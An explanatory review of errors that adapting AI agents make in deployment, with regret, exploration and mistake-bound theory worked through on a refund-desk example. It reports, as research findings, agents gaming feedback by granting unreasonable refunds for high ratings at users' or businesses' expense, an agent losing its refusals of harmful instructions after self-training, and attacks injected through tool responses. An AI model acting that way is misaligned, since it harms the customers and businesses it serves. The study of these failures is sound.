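# Mistakes AI agents make while adapting in deployment, and how to account for them

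## What counts as a mistake made while adapting

An AI agent is an AI system, usually a language model connected to software tools, that takes a series of actions to complete a task. It may search a customer database, edit a file, send an e-mail or pay out money. Some agents adapt as they work. Adaptation here means any change in an agent's behaviour after release that its own experience causes. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test for what it calls a self-evolving agent. The agent must alter its model, context, tools or structure on the basis of its own attempts or feedback, with the aim of doing better later, and the effect must persist. An agent that follows an instruction once and then carries on as before fails that test.

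Some of the mistakes an agent makes while learning in deployment are normal for an agent new to the job, some come from having learned the wrong thing, and some would have happened anyway. The remedy depends on the type of mistake and on where the agent stores what it has learned.

### Where an agent keeps its experience

An agent can adapt most quickly through its context, the text a model reads when it acts. This text includes the task, the conversation so far, tool results and perhaps records of earlier tasks. Learning through it is called in-context learning. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* that this needs no training, so an agent can use an experience on the next task. The experience lasts only while it fits into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can read at once, which old and new experiences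 must share. A bad lesson is easy to undo in principle, because it is gone once someone removes the text or the session ends.

*RRSI* (Lee, 2026) defines the harness as the software around a model with frozen weights, including the prompts, control flow, tools, memory and context management. An agent changes its harness when it writes itself a note, saves a procedure as a reusable skill or builds a tool. *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* (Wang, 2026) observes that an agent can get better at its job this way without a new model. *Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026) describes two ways to make such updates. The agent may write them while it works, or a later job may extract lessons from recent records. The updates may apply to one user, one organisation or every copy of the agent. Chase classifies configurable notes and skills as "context", but Lee's wider definition suits the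 study of mistakes better because a saved note outlives the task that produced it. The note stays until the agent or a person deletes or overwrites it. An operator who keeps old versions can restore one, provided somebody works out which note did the damage. *Self-Harness* (Hu, 2026) describes an earlier check, in which the agent studies its failures, proposes changes to its own harness, and keeps a change only after regression testing, which looks for things the change has broken.

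The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Changing them takes further training, which is slower and more expensive than writing a note. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained the model on 16 attempts at a time in their experiments. What a model learns this way persists without taking up room in the context, but an update that helps with one task can hurt others. Chase adds that developers mostly train one set of weights for the whole agent, so a bad update tends to affect everyone who uses it. Loading an earlier copy of the weights removes the bad update, but also anything the agent has correctly learned since. Training the fault out is less reliable. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried this on a model that had become less safe through self-training. The extra training raised its share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below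 its original level.

### Four errors at a refund desk

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests agents that handle refunds in the simulated back office of an online shop. An agent must apply the current refund policy instead of an outdated one, subtract refunds the customer has already had, avoid paying a different customer of the same name, and notice a memo with a dull title that moves the promised delivery dates during a strike. The agents start every task afresh, so when one pays the wrong customer, it makes an error that any fixed agent of the same ability might make, and learning did not cause it. Luck also plays a part in the failures. Canale and Soulis took 124 clean failures and had the agents try each task twice more. They classed 78 as systematic, meaning that the agent failed at least two of the three attempts.

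Suppose the shop accepts returns for 60 days on orders placed in December, instead of its usual 30, and no document the agent can open mentions this. In its first January, the agent refuses a return 45 days after one of these orders. A capable new employee would do the same. After a correction or two, the agent notes the rule and stops making the error. An agent without memory would also make the error in its first January, but it would repeat it every January after that. The error is tied to adaptation because experience can remove it.

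A stored lesson can also be false. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent over 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was steady until it collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it acted as though refunds bring high ratings. They tested only one model with ten queries per check, so the exact round of the collapse is weak evidence. In a larger and more reliable test, they gave seven models 40 cases they had written from sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60% of cases, leading models repeated what had scored well before, at the expense of the user or the business. Without the history, the rate was zero for every model.

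The agent may also regress, meaning it stops doing something it used to do correctly. Say the shop trains its refund agent on a month of exchange requests, and the agent stops subtracting earlier refunds, a step it had never missed. This can happen even if everything it learned about exchanges is correct. Shao and colleagues found a more serious case, in which an agent that operates a computer refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before its self-training but did neither afterwards. Regressions can also occur when the weights don't change. *EvoHarnessBench*, a test from Salesforce's research group, adds tools, skills and helper agents in stages and checks whether an agent can still do the tasks it had solved. The largest loss in backward transfer, the change in results on earlier tasks, was 34.7%. The additions in that part of the test came from outside, so the agent was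 not adapting in the strict sense, but an agent that keeps adding its own tools may well run the same risk.

The unlearned local rule, the false lesson and the regression are mistakes made while adapting, but the mistaken namesake is not. These categories can overlap, because a false lesson can cause a regression. The service agent, for example, behaved steadily until it stored the wrong rule about ratings.

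A stateless baseline, meaning the same agent run on each task with no memory of earlier tasks, helps to sort them. The pattern to expect is roughly this, if the agent already had the lost skill at release:

| Error | Agent with no memory | Learning agent, at first | Learning agent, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the wrong namesake | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Does not know the December rule | wrong | wrong | right |
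| Has stored "refunds bring ratings" | right | right | wrong |
| Has lost the habit of subtracting earlier refunds | right | right | wrong |

The bottom two rows are identical. Telling them apart takes a look at what the agent has stored, and where it has stored it.

### Why a log of failures is not enough

Most operators have far less information than that table contains. They have a log entry showing that on 20 January the agent refused a return on day 45 and the customer complained. The entry would be the same whether the agent had misread the order date, had never seen the December rule, had saved a note that late December returns are usually fraudulent, or had applied the rule correctly until last week's update.

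Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label read off a finished run, even from the full transcript, cannot separate the cause of a failure from something that merely accompanied it. For example, in their own analysis of 9,199 safety benchmark runs in which an attack on the agent had succeeded, responses from outside services had carried the attack in 84.9% of the runs. But services carried the attack in 84.6% of the benchmark's labelled tasks, so the 84.9% figure is little evidence that attacks carried by services are more likely to succeed.

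Failures can also be wrongly blamed on stored lessons. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) reports on robots that work from a written memory of earlier attempts. They failed 93 of 510 test episodes, and in 41 of those failures the robot was replaying coordinates from its memory. The memory may not have caused all 41 failures. On a nut-tightening task, more than half of the robot's movement points were near stored coordinates in each of the six failures, but also in each of the 14 successes.

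A rerun does settle the matter. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose freezing the agent and its surroundings partway through the task, changing only the history the agent sees, and letting it continue. At the refund desk, that means rerunning the task with the suspicious note deleted or with the December rule supplied. Testing for a suspected regression from training means replacing this week's weights with last week's. If the agent still fails in all of these reruns, and also fails with no memory, the error was probably an ordinary one.

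Freezing a running agent is difficult, though, because a snapshot can miss part of its state. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states into freshly started programs, the copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator, and the differences vanished once they saved that too. Damage can also lie outside the agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in one program. Success per bug fell from 58.9% to 36.5% when agents had to build on the code their earlier work had left behind instead of a clean copy. Wiping the agent's memory would leave the broken code in place.

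Canale and Soulis tested how well 13 frontier models could repair failed runs. They gave each model the full record of a run, told it that the run had failed, and let it replace one action at one step. The original agent then continued from that step five times. The score is the share of those continuations that succeeded, minus the share that succeeded when the agent repeated its original action. The subtraction removes credit for failures that a second try would have fixed anyway. The best model, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 percentage points, and 5 of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. A successful repair need not reveal the original cause, and some failures may need more than one changed action, so the score is only a rough guide to how well the models understood what went wrong. Even so, the models had advantages that a manager skimming complaints lacks, because they had the whole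 record and knew for certain that something was wrong.

### Errors that buy information

Some errors are worth making. An agent explores when it takes an action partly to learn from it, at the risk of a worse result now, and exploits when it uses the best option known so far. An agent that never explores can keep a mediocre habit permanently, because it would never discover a better one.

Whether an agent should try a new method depends on how many more cases it will handle and whether it will learn the results. Suppose the refund agent's usual way of settling damage claims satisfies 70% of customers, and a new way is equally likely to satisfy 80% or 50%. A trial of the new way then satisfies 65% on average, so twenty trials mean one fewer satisfied customer in expectation. Twenty trials are usually enough to tell which rate is the true one. If the new way is better, the agent switches and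 satisfies ten more customers in every hundred. If not, it returns to the old way. Ignoring the occasional wrong conclusion, the average gain is five satisfied customers per hundred later claims, which makes up for the trials after about twenty claims. The trials are therefore well worth running if a thousand claims remain, but not if only ten do. They are also not worth running if nobody tells the agent how the customers felt, because the expected loss is the same and the agent learns nothing.

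Language models do not reliably handle this trade-off well. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed budget of simulated laboratory measurements, each noisy enough that a high reading could mean a good candidate or a lucky draw. Three models spent most of their budget re-testing candidates. On an artificially generated set of candidates, another model trusted single readings, and all five ended with a worse choice than a basic scripted strategy. Giving the models a plain list of untried candidates reduced the re-testing. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models also often settled early on a middling option and spent the rest of their budget testing options close to it.

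Training can make this worse. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let agents explore an environment without a task and counted how many of its important places, objects and states they discovered. One small model found 28.5% of them before further training aimed at completing tasks, and 18.8% after. Ineffective exploration could also make an agent less successful on later tasks than if it had not explored.

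A useful experiment and a pointless error may look the same to an observer. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* that it is challenging to tell exploration from exploitation by an agent's actions alone, without access to its internal policy. Their method for measuring both kinds of error relies on controlled environments, and a refund desk is not a controlled environment.

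An error can also give the agent false information, which is worse than none. The high rating after the unreasonable refund was real feedback, but the service agent learned the wrong lesson from it. Similarly, *Hippo* (2026) notes that a single attempt may fail because the plan was bad or because the agent carried out a good plan badly. If the agent writes down the wrong explanation, it will retrieve that note on later tasks and trust it as a precedent. Agents that kept accumulating experience without consolidating it could eventually do worse than they would with no memory.

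This is the old trade-off between plasticity, how well a learner picks up new things, and stability, how well it keeps what it learned earlier. An agent that can adopt the December rule after one correction can also adopt "refunds bring ratings" after one rating. A slower learner would resist the bad lesson but turn away more customers on day 45 before learning the December rule. No learning speed eliminates both errors, but better feedback and better checks on what the agent stores can reduce them.

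Anyone who deploys such an agent needs to know how these errors arise in the context, the harness and the weights, and which of them the operator can undo. They also need to know how to count the errors, because some are acceptable as part of learning, while regret, the usual measure of losses during learning, adds up every loss against a chosen comparator. Finally, they need to know whether the customer turned away in January, the shop, or the company that built the agent bears the loss.

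## Regret as a measure of what learning costs

Researchers who study learning by trial and error usually measure the reward lost during learning as regret, which is the reward that another way of acting, called the comparator, would have earned over the same tasks, minus the reward the learner earned. The standard setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among several slot machines, each of which pays out at its own unknown rate, and learns only about the machine just played. A refund agent with several ways of settling a claim is in the same position, because it sees how a customer reacts to the procedure it chose but not how that customer would have reacted to another.

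Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, define regret after n rounds as the total payoff of the single option that turned out best over those rounds, minus the total the learner collected. For options with fixed payoff rates they mostly work with a variant called pseudo-regret, which uses average payoffs and so ignores luck. The calculations below use this variant too. Each option has a gap, meaning the best option's average payoff minus its own, and then:

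cumulative regret = the sum, over all options, of gap × expected number of times the learner chose that option

Suppose the shop's agent has 1,000 refund claims to handle and two procedures to choose from. One satisfies 90% of customers and the other 60%, but the agent does not know which is which. Each use of the worse procedure adds 0.3 to the agent's regret, because it satisfies 0.3 fewer customers per claim on average, even if that customer happens to be happy. Using the better procedure adds no regret, even when it fails. An agent that used it from the start would have zero regret and about 100 dissatisfied customers. Regret therefore leaves out any error the comparator would also have made, often including ordinary ones such as paying the wrong customer of the same name.

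### A thousand refunds

A simple strategy is to try each procedure m times and then use whichever did better for all the remaining claims. In their machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) call this explore-then-commit. Its expected loss has two parts. The trials contribute m × 0.3, because only those of the worse procedure lose anything. The remaining 1,000 − 2m claims add 0.3 each if the agent commits to the worse procedure, so they contribute (1,000 − 2m) × 0.3 times the probability that it does.

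Take m = 5. The better procedure satisfies exactly four of its five customers with probability 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 32.8%. The worse one satisfies all five with probability 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. Both happen together 2.55% of the time, and the agent then picks the wrong procedure. Adding up every combination in which the worse procedure comes out ahead gives 5.60%. The two tie 15.80% of the time, and if the agent tosses a coin, half of the ties go wrong as well. The chance of a wrong commitment is therefore 5.60% + 7.90% = 13.50%. The same sums for m = 25 give a much smaller chance:

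| | m = 5 | m = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss during the trials (m × 0.3) | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Claims left (1,000 − 2m) | 990 | 950 |
| Worse procedure comes out ahead | 5.60% | 0.27% |
| The two procedures tie | 15.80% | 0.47% |
| Agent commits to the worse one | 13.50% | 0.507% |
| Expected loss after committing | 40.1 | 1.4 |
| Total expected loss | 41.6 | 8.9 |

So the agent that makes five times as many mistakes on purpose loses about a fifth as much. More trials do not always help, though. Hardt and Recht give a formula for m that assumes the agent knows the size of the gap but not which option is better, and here it gives m = 139. A wrong commitment is then practically impossible, but the trials alone lose 41.7 satisfied customers, as much as the agent loses with five trials of each option. The formula gives such a high m because it rests on an inequality that has to hold for any payoffs between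 0 and 1. With m = 25, that inequality guarantees only that the chance of a wrong commitment is below 57%, while the actual chance is about 0.5%.

### Why a good learner has to make some mistakes

No cleverer strategy gets the loss down to zero. In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower bound on regret, which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi restate for payoffs that are either success or failure. The bound applies to strategies that do well whatever the true success rates are. Precisely, the expected number of times such a strategy picks any inferior option must grow more slowly than every positive power of n, the number of tasks. As n increases, the regret of any such strategy divided by ln n (the natural logarithm of n) eventually comes to at least

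the sum, over all inferior options, of gap ÷ kl(p, q)

where p is the inferior option's success rate, q is the best option's, and

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This last quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence each try of the worse option gives, on average, that its success rate is p and not q. For the two refund procedures it is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.311 per try. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91, so the agent needs about 6.91 ÷ 0.311 = 22 tries of the worse procedure. Each try loses an average of 0.3 satisfied customers, for a total of about 6.7. Ten times as many claims would increase the total loss by only 2.2 customers.

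The proof compares two worlds. The second procedure satisfies 60% of customers in the first world and slightly more than 90% in the second, where it is the better choice. An agent that has hardly tried the second procedure cannot tell which world it is in. If it neglects the procedure in the first world, it will often neglect it in the second, where doing so causes high regret. To do well in both worlds, an agent has to keep trying the second procedure until the evidence rules out the second world, and in the first world those tries are mistakes.

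The bound does not apply to strategies that do badly on some problems. An agent that always uses the first procedure has no regret if that procedure is the best, but otherwise loses an average of 0.3 satisfied customers per claim forever. Explore-then-commit with a fixed m is also exempt, though less obviously. With m = 25, its expected loss over 1,000 claims is close to the bound. Over a million claims, its expected loss is about 1,500 satisfied customers, compared with a bound of about 13, because one agent in 200 commits to the wrong procedure and never finds out. Other methods keep testing an option for as long as its true rate could plausibly be the highest. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe one, KL-UCB, whose regret for success-or-failure payoffs grows at essentially the slowest possible rate.

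The bound is only a guide for a shop with 1,000 claims, because it describes the limit of very many tasks. If the procedures satisfied 90% and 85%, the same formula would give a "minimum" loss of 28, but an agent that chose by coin toss for every claim would lose only 25. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, prove that regret grows almost linearly at first, while the learner cannot yet tell the options apart. The slow logarithmic growth comes only in a final phase, which a learner with many options may never reach. They also point out that a learner that knows the best attainable payoff in advance can keep its total regret below a fixed limit however long it runs. A manager can therefore help the agent by telling it that 90% is achievable, even without saying how to achieve it.

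### When only the final choice counts, and when the best choice changes

Sometimes only the option chosen after the trials matters. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast a medical trial for a severe disease with the testing of a face cream. A patient who gets the wrong treatment in the trial suffers for it, so every choice counts. The maker of the cream tests several formulas and cares only about the quality of the one it sells. The measure for the second case is simple regret, the gap between the best option and the one the learner finally recommends. An agent that practises in a copy of the refund system before it meets any customers is in the cream maker's position. After five practice trials of each procedure, its expected simple regret is 13.50% × 0.3, or about 0.04 satisfied customers per claim. After 25 trials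 of each, it is about 0.0015.

Bubeck and colleagues prove that, with three or more options, the smaller the cumulative regret a strategy guarantees, the larger its simple regret must be in some cases. Trying all options equally often makes expected simple regret shrink exponentially with the number of trials. A strategy that keeps cumulative regret as low as possible tries the inferior options too rarely to match this, so its simple regret shrinks much more slowly, at best like a power of the number of trials. With only a few trials, though, it can still have the lower simple regret. The theorem is a reason not to judge an agent's rehearsal by how few mistakes it made.

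Cumulative regret also assumes that one option stays the best. Suppose the first procedure satisfies 90% of customers for 500 claims and 60% for the next 500, because a new payment provider has made it slower, while the second goes from 60% to 90%. Either procedure, used throughout, would satisfy 750 customers. An agent that always uses the first has zero regret against the best fixed choice, even though it missed the change. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) uses a stricter measure, dynamic regret, which compares the learner with whichever option is best at each moment. Using the best procedure for each claim would satisfy 900 customers, so the agent's dynamic regret is 150. An agent that switched 50 claims after the change would have a dynamic regret of 15 and a regret of minus 135 against the best fixed procedure.

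Dynamic regret is the more natural measure for a deployed agent, but it is harder to keep low. If the best procedure could change with every claim, past experience would be worthless. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how often and how much the world changes, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues count only the changes in which option is best. Their method's regret grows roughly with the square root of options × tasks × (changes + 1), and the method does not need to know the number of changes in advance. An agent that has settled on one procedure gets no new information about the other, so it must occasionally use the one it believes to be worse, in case that procedure has improved. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that this exploration adds to regret even when payoffs contain so little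 noise that a single try is very informative.

### Four ways to lose nine customers

Each agent in this table handles 1,000 claims at a shop whose best procedure satisfies 90% of customers, and each has a cumulative regret of 9.

| What the agent does | Choices more than 0.1 below the best | Last such choice |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the 60% procedure for the first 30 claims, then the best one | 30 | claim 30 |
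| Uses the 60% procedure on every 33rd claim | 30 | claim 990 |
| Uses a procedure that satisfies 89.1% on every claim | 0 | none |
| Uses a procedure that always fails on the last 10 claims | 10 | claim 1,000 |

Most shops would be content with the agent that satisfies 89.1%, and would want to know at once about the one that has begun to fail every time. The agent in the top row may have been learning. The agent in the second row has had the evidence for hundreds of claims and still makes the same error, which could be a sensible occasional check or a fault. Total regret does not distinguish these agents. It also does not separate mistakes made while exploring from those caused by a false lesson or a regression, if they add the same amount of regret.

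Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) make this criticism in *Unifying PAC and Regret* with an example from medicine. A system that learns which drug to give might cause a few severe complications or many minor side effects, and a bound on regret treats the two alike if they add up to the same total. They add that an algorithm with the best possible regret guarantee may go on making serious mistakes forever, as long as these become rare enough. This follows from the same logic as the lower bound. A strategy that must never fully rule out the inferior procedure has to keep using it on a customer now and then.

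Choosing better rewards answers part of the objection. Thirty uses of the 60% procedure lose nine satisfied customers whether the orders were worth $20 or $2,000. If the reward is the order value the shop keeps when the customer is satisfied, the same thirty uses cost $180 in one case and $18,000 in the other. Somebody then has to put a price on every outcome, including a customer's lost afternoon. A price may be the wrong tool for an error that nobody can undo, and methods such as conservative bandits instead limit what the learner may risk while it learns. The operator also has to compute regret by group to see who bore the losses.

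Averaging over possible runs also hides how much they differ. The agent with 25 trials of each procedure has an expected loss of 8.9, but if each trial is counted at its average payoff, about 995 of every 1,000 such agents lose 7.5, and the other five or so commit to the wrong procedure and lose 292.5. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, show that a similar pattern is unavoidable for algorithms tuned to have the lowest possible expected regret. Their regret has a very heavy tail, so disastrous runs are rare but far more likely than a bell curve would suggest. Extra exploration makes these runs less likely but raises the average regret. Regret can also grow much faster than the theory predicts if the assumptions about the payoffs are even slightly off. A low average may satisfy a company that runs thousands of separate learners, but a shop that runs only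 one has more reason to ask about the bad runs.

### The choice of comparator

Hardt and Recht warn that low regret means little if the comparison policy is itself poor. If the shop's only two procedures satisfied 40% and 35% of customers, an agent that quickly settled on the first would have very little regret, but about 600 of every 1,000 customers would still be unhappy.

A language model system can have lower regret than another and still fail more often. *Where Should Learning Live?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that choose repeatedly during deployment among ready-made prompts, ready-made adapters (small sets of additional weights), or pairs of the two. The experiments ran the model Qwen3.5-9B on Spider, a test in which a model turns questions into database queries. The system that could choose only the prompt had lower regret relative to the best available prompt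 than the system choosing pairs had relative to the best pair. Yet it failed on more queries, because the strongest combinations were not on its list. Kim and colleagues measure every system against the best fixed pair and split its total loss into the regret from choosing badly within the available list, the loss from having a restricted list, and the benefit or harm from the system's actual history of choices. An operator who sees only the regret within the list might keep improving how the agent chooses when the problem is the list.

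Regret compares what happened with what would have happened under another policy, and it usually assumes that the rest of the world would have behaved the same way. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that regret becomes ambiguous when the environment reacts to the learner. Suppose customers discover that the agent pays claims without a receipt, and the number of such claims doubles. It makes little sense to ask what a stricter agent would have earned on the same claims, because it would not have received the extra ones.

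Even when the comparison makes sense, calculating regret requires knowing the comparator's payoff. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), language models chose among options alone or in groups whose members could see one another's choices. The researchers knew the average payoff of every option, so they could calculate regret exactly. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, accumulated more regret in a group than alone. A shop that uses an agent to learn which of two procedures satisfies more customers doesn't know the true satisfaction rates, so it can't calculate the agent's regret exactly.

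An operator who doesn't know the best possible total can still compare two agents by subtracting one's regret from the other's. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reports each method's regret minus that of a method that chooses at random. If the unknown best total is G and the two methods earned A and B, the difference in their regrets is (G − A) − (G − B) = B − A. G cancels, so the operator needs only the two observed totals. Benchmarks that report an agent's gain over its stateless baseline rely on a similar subtraction. The operator can tell from the difference which agent did better and by how much, but not whether either did well.

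### Limits on the number of mistakes

One can also count the choices that fall too far short, instead of adding up losses. Dann and colleagues discuss a long-established guarantee of this kind called PAC ("probably approximately correct"). The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's policy is more than ε worse than the best policy in fewer than a stated number of episodes (complete attempts at a task), however long the learner runs. Hardt and Recht instead use the term for the quality of the policy a learner has after a fixed amount of practice, which is closer to simple regret.

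With a tolerance of 0.1, every use of the 60% refund procedure counts as a mistake and no use of an 85% procedure does. An agent could settle on the 85% procedure permanently and satisfy 50 fewer customers per thousand claims than it would with the best procedure, without any of those claims counting as a mistake. Dann and colleagues point out that this is a real danger, because many algorithms designed for PAC guarantees deliberately stop learning once they are within the tolerance.

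Dann and colleagues propose Uniform-PAC, which limits how often the learner may fall short of the best policy by more than ε, for every tolerance ε at once. The learner may have many small shortfalls but only a few large ones, and the limit grows no faster than a power of 1/ε. Because a smaller tolerance always applies, the learner cannot stop improving once it meets a particular one. They prove that, except with probability δ, a learner with this guarantee converges to the best policy and has low cumulative regret. At the refund desk, the guarantee would allow an agent to be slightly worse than the best for a long time, but not to keep going back to the 60% procedure forever.

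The exception matters because Dann and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can both limit its total number of mistakes and keep expected regret low in every world. Suppose an agent is guaranteed to use an inferior procedure only a limited number of times. In another world, where that procedure is actually the better one, a run of bad luck may lead the agent to abandon it permanently. Because of that chance, the agent's expected regret in that world grows in proportion to the number of claims. To keep expected regret low in every world, the agent would have to keep trying both procedures forever, so it would never stop making mistakes. Uniform-PAC resolves the conflict by allowing a small probability of permanent failure, as does the agent that commits after 25 trials. Whether that is acceptable depends on what permanent failure would mean, and on whether anybody would notice and restart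 the agent.

Dann and colleagues also built an algorithm, UBEV, that satisfies the new criterion, and tested it on randomly generated problems with 5, 50 and 200 possible situations and three actions. Its limit on the number of bad episodes grows with the number of situations and actions, and roughly quadruples when the tolerance is halved. An agent that reads customers' messages hardly ever meets exactly the same situation twice, so such a limit would probably be far too large to be useful. The idea is easier to apply to reporting results. An operator with a trusted way of judging past decisions can count how many fell short by more than a small, a medium and a large amount. These counts would be quite different for the four agents that each lost nine customers.

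Mistake bounds go further and limit the total number of errors in advance. Suppose the shop's return window for December orders is a whole number of days from 30 to 93, which makes 64 possibilities, and a supervisor corrects every wrong decision. For each return, the agent makes the decision that most of the remaining possibilities support. If that decision is wrong, the agent can discard every possibility that supported it, which is at least half of those remaining. After six mistakes only one possibility can be left, so the agent never makes a seventh. In general, the limit is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible rules.

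Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, prove a limit of the same size for a system that has to produce new valid examples of an unknown language after seeing valid ones. They argue that the field's usual measure, the time of the last mistake, overlooks how many mistakes the system makes while learning. It gives the same score to a system that produces nonsense a million times before getting everything right and one that makes its only mistake at step one million. For a finite list of possible languages, their algorithm makes few mistakes and also makes its last one as early as any algorithm can guarantee. For an infinite list, they prove that these two aims conflict. If the true language is number i on the list, an algorithm can keep its mistakes to roughly the logarithm of i, but only by giving up the best known guarantees on when the mistakes will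 end.

The number of mistakes can have a fixed limit here, while the Lai–Robbins bound keeps growing, because the supervisor's corrections are always right and each one rules out possibilities with certainty. An unhappy customer rules out nothing, since even the best procedure fails one time in ten. A fixed limit also requires the true rule to be on the agent's list. If the shop treats gift orders differently and no possibility on the list allows for that, the agent may discard the entire list and still not know what to do. Kleinberg and colleagues extend their results to noisy feedback, but the limit then rises with the amount of noise. An operator who wants fewer mistakes may do better to spend money on reliable corrections than on a cleverer strategy for exploring.

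### A florist measured against a clairvoyant

*Learning to bid and bundle* (Mohammadi, November 2026) applied these ideas to a simulated online florist. The agent, which is not a language model, sells bouquets at $50 and vases at $20. Each selling season starts with 15 bouquets and has 20 periods. In every period the agent decides how much to bid for a click on a search advertisement and how large a discount to give on a bouquet bought with a vase. It must learn how clicks respond to bids, how much shoppers will pay and how widely they differ. It starts with a list of 125 possible markets and a probability for each. Each period, it draws one market at random using those probabilities, takes the actions that would be best in that market, and updates the probabilities based on what it observes.

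The agent is compared with a clairvoyant seller that knows the true market but not what each shopper will do. Over 500 seasons, averaged across markets, the agent earned $33.60 less in total than the clairvoyant. The shortfall was $109.40 for an otherwise similar agent that drew a market only once per season, and $74.00 for a planner that always acted on its current best estimates. In a strong market, where the clairvoyant earned about $804 per season, the agent's total shortfall was $25.40, of which $22.10 came in the first ten seasons. The planner's shortfall there was only $11.40, because its normal decisions happened to be informative and it spent nothing on deliberate experiments. In two weak markets, the agent's shortfalls were larger, at $91.30 and $160.70, or 12% and 23% of one season's revenue.

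These figures depend heavily on the comparator. A seller that knew the strong market but had to keep one bid and one discount throughout would lose $4,674 relative to the clairvoyant, which adjusts both as stock runs down. The agent's regret would be about minus $4,650 if measured against the best fixed action, the usual comparator in bandit problems. Both measures of regret are correct, but only the comparison with the clairvoyant shows how much the agent lost by not knowing its market.

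Mohammadi also tested the learners in a market where advertising was worthwhile, but gave them a starting belief that put 98% probability on it having next to no effect. The planner placed no bids in 200 runs of 1,000 seasons each. Without a bid it received no information about paid clicks, so its belief never changed. Its regret was about $465 per season, more than half of what the clairvoyant earned. The agent that drew a new market every period placed its first bid after about three seasons, and its regret totaled about $2,000. A real florist using the planner would have seen steady sales and no errors. The regret was visible only because Mohammadi had written the simulation and knew what the clairvoyant would earn.

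These results come from a simulation that Mohammadi did not fit to any retailer's records, and the true market was usually one of the 125 possibilities the agent considered. When the true market was not among them, the agent kept losing a little every season, though a finer list of possibilities reduced the loss. When the market weakened every 40 seasons, learners that used only the last 40 seasons of data had a third less regret than those that kept all their data.

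In a further test, some shoppers who saw the discount fall waited for it to recover, but the clairvoyant still set discounts as if nobody waited. In a weak market with very patient shoppers, its changing discounts encouraged them to wait, and it earned 85.4% of what it would have earned if nobody had waited. A learner that kept one discount all season gave them no reason to wait and earned 94.1% of that amount. The learner's regret against the clairvoyant was therefore negative, even though the clairvoyant had knowledge of the market from the start.

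## Mistakes from learning in context

An agent that learns in context works in a loop. Its software puts the task and a record of earlier attempts and their results into the prompt. The model chooses an action, the environment returns a result, and the software adds both to the record. Unlike a classical bandit algorithm, this loop has no formula that determines when to retry an option that has done badly, so a retry depends entirely on how the model interprets the prompt.

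The record can be raw or summarized. A raw record for the refund agent lists every claim, the procedure used and the customer's reaction. A summary might include only the overall results, with one procedure satisfying 85% of 140 customers and the other 70% of 60.

### Committing too early

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave language models five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. GPT-4 played 20 runs of 500 rounds with a plain prompt and a raw record of past rounds. In more than 60% of those runs, it pressed the best button only a handful of times and then never again.

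A run has a suffix failure at round t if the agent never chooses the best option from round t to the end, and the suffix failure rate is the share of runs in which this happens. Krishnamurthy and colleagues counted these failures because rewards were so noisy that comparing total rewards would have taken far more runs than they could carry out. Counting suffix failures, like measuring regret, requires knowing which option is best.

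Such a failure does not correct itself, because the agent gets no more results from the option it has dropped. Suppose a simple program presses each button once and then always presses the one with the highest average so far. The best button fails on its first press with probability 40%, and at least one of the other four pays out on its first press with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. If both happen, the best button's average stays at zero while the other's stays above zero, so the program never returns to the best button. This happens in 35% of runs, and the program can also abandon the best button in other ways. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) simulated 1,000 runs with the same payout rates, and the program had a suffix failure halfway through 500 rounds in 46.5% of them.

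Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that only one of the combinations of model and prompt they tried explored well. It was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's results, and an instruction to reason step by step. It failed without the summary. Some other combinations failed in the opposite way, by pressing all the buttons about equally often and never settling on one. An agent that does this has no suffix failures, so a low rate of suffix failures is not enough to show that an agent learns well.

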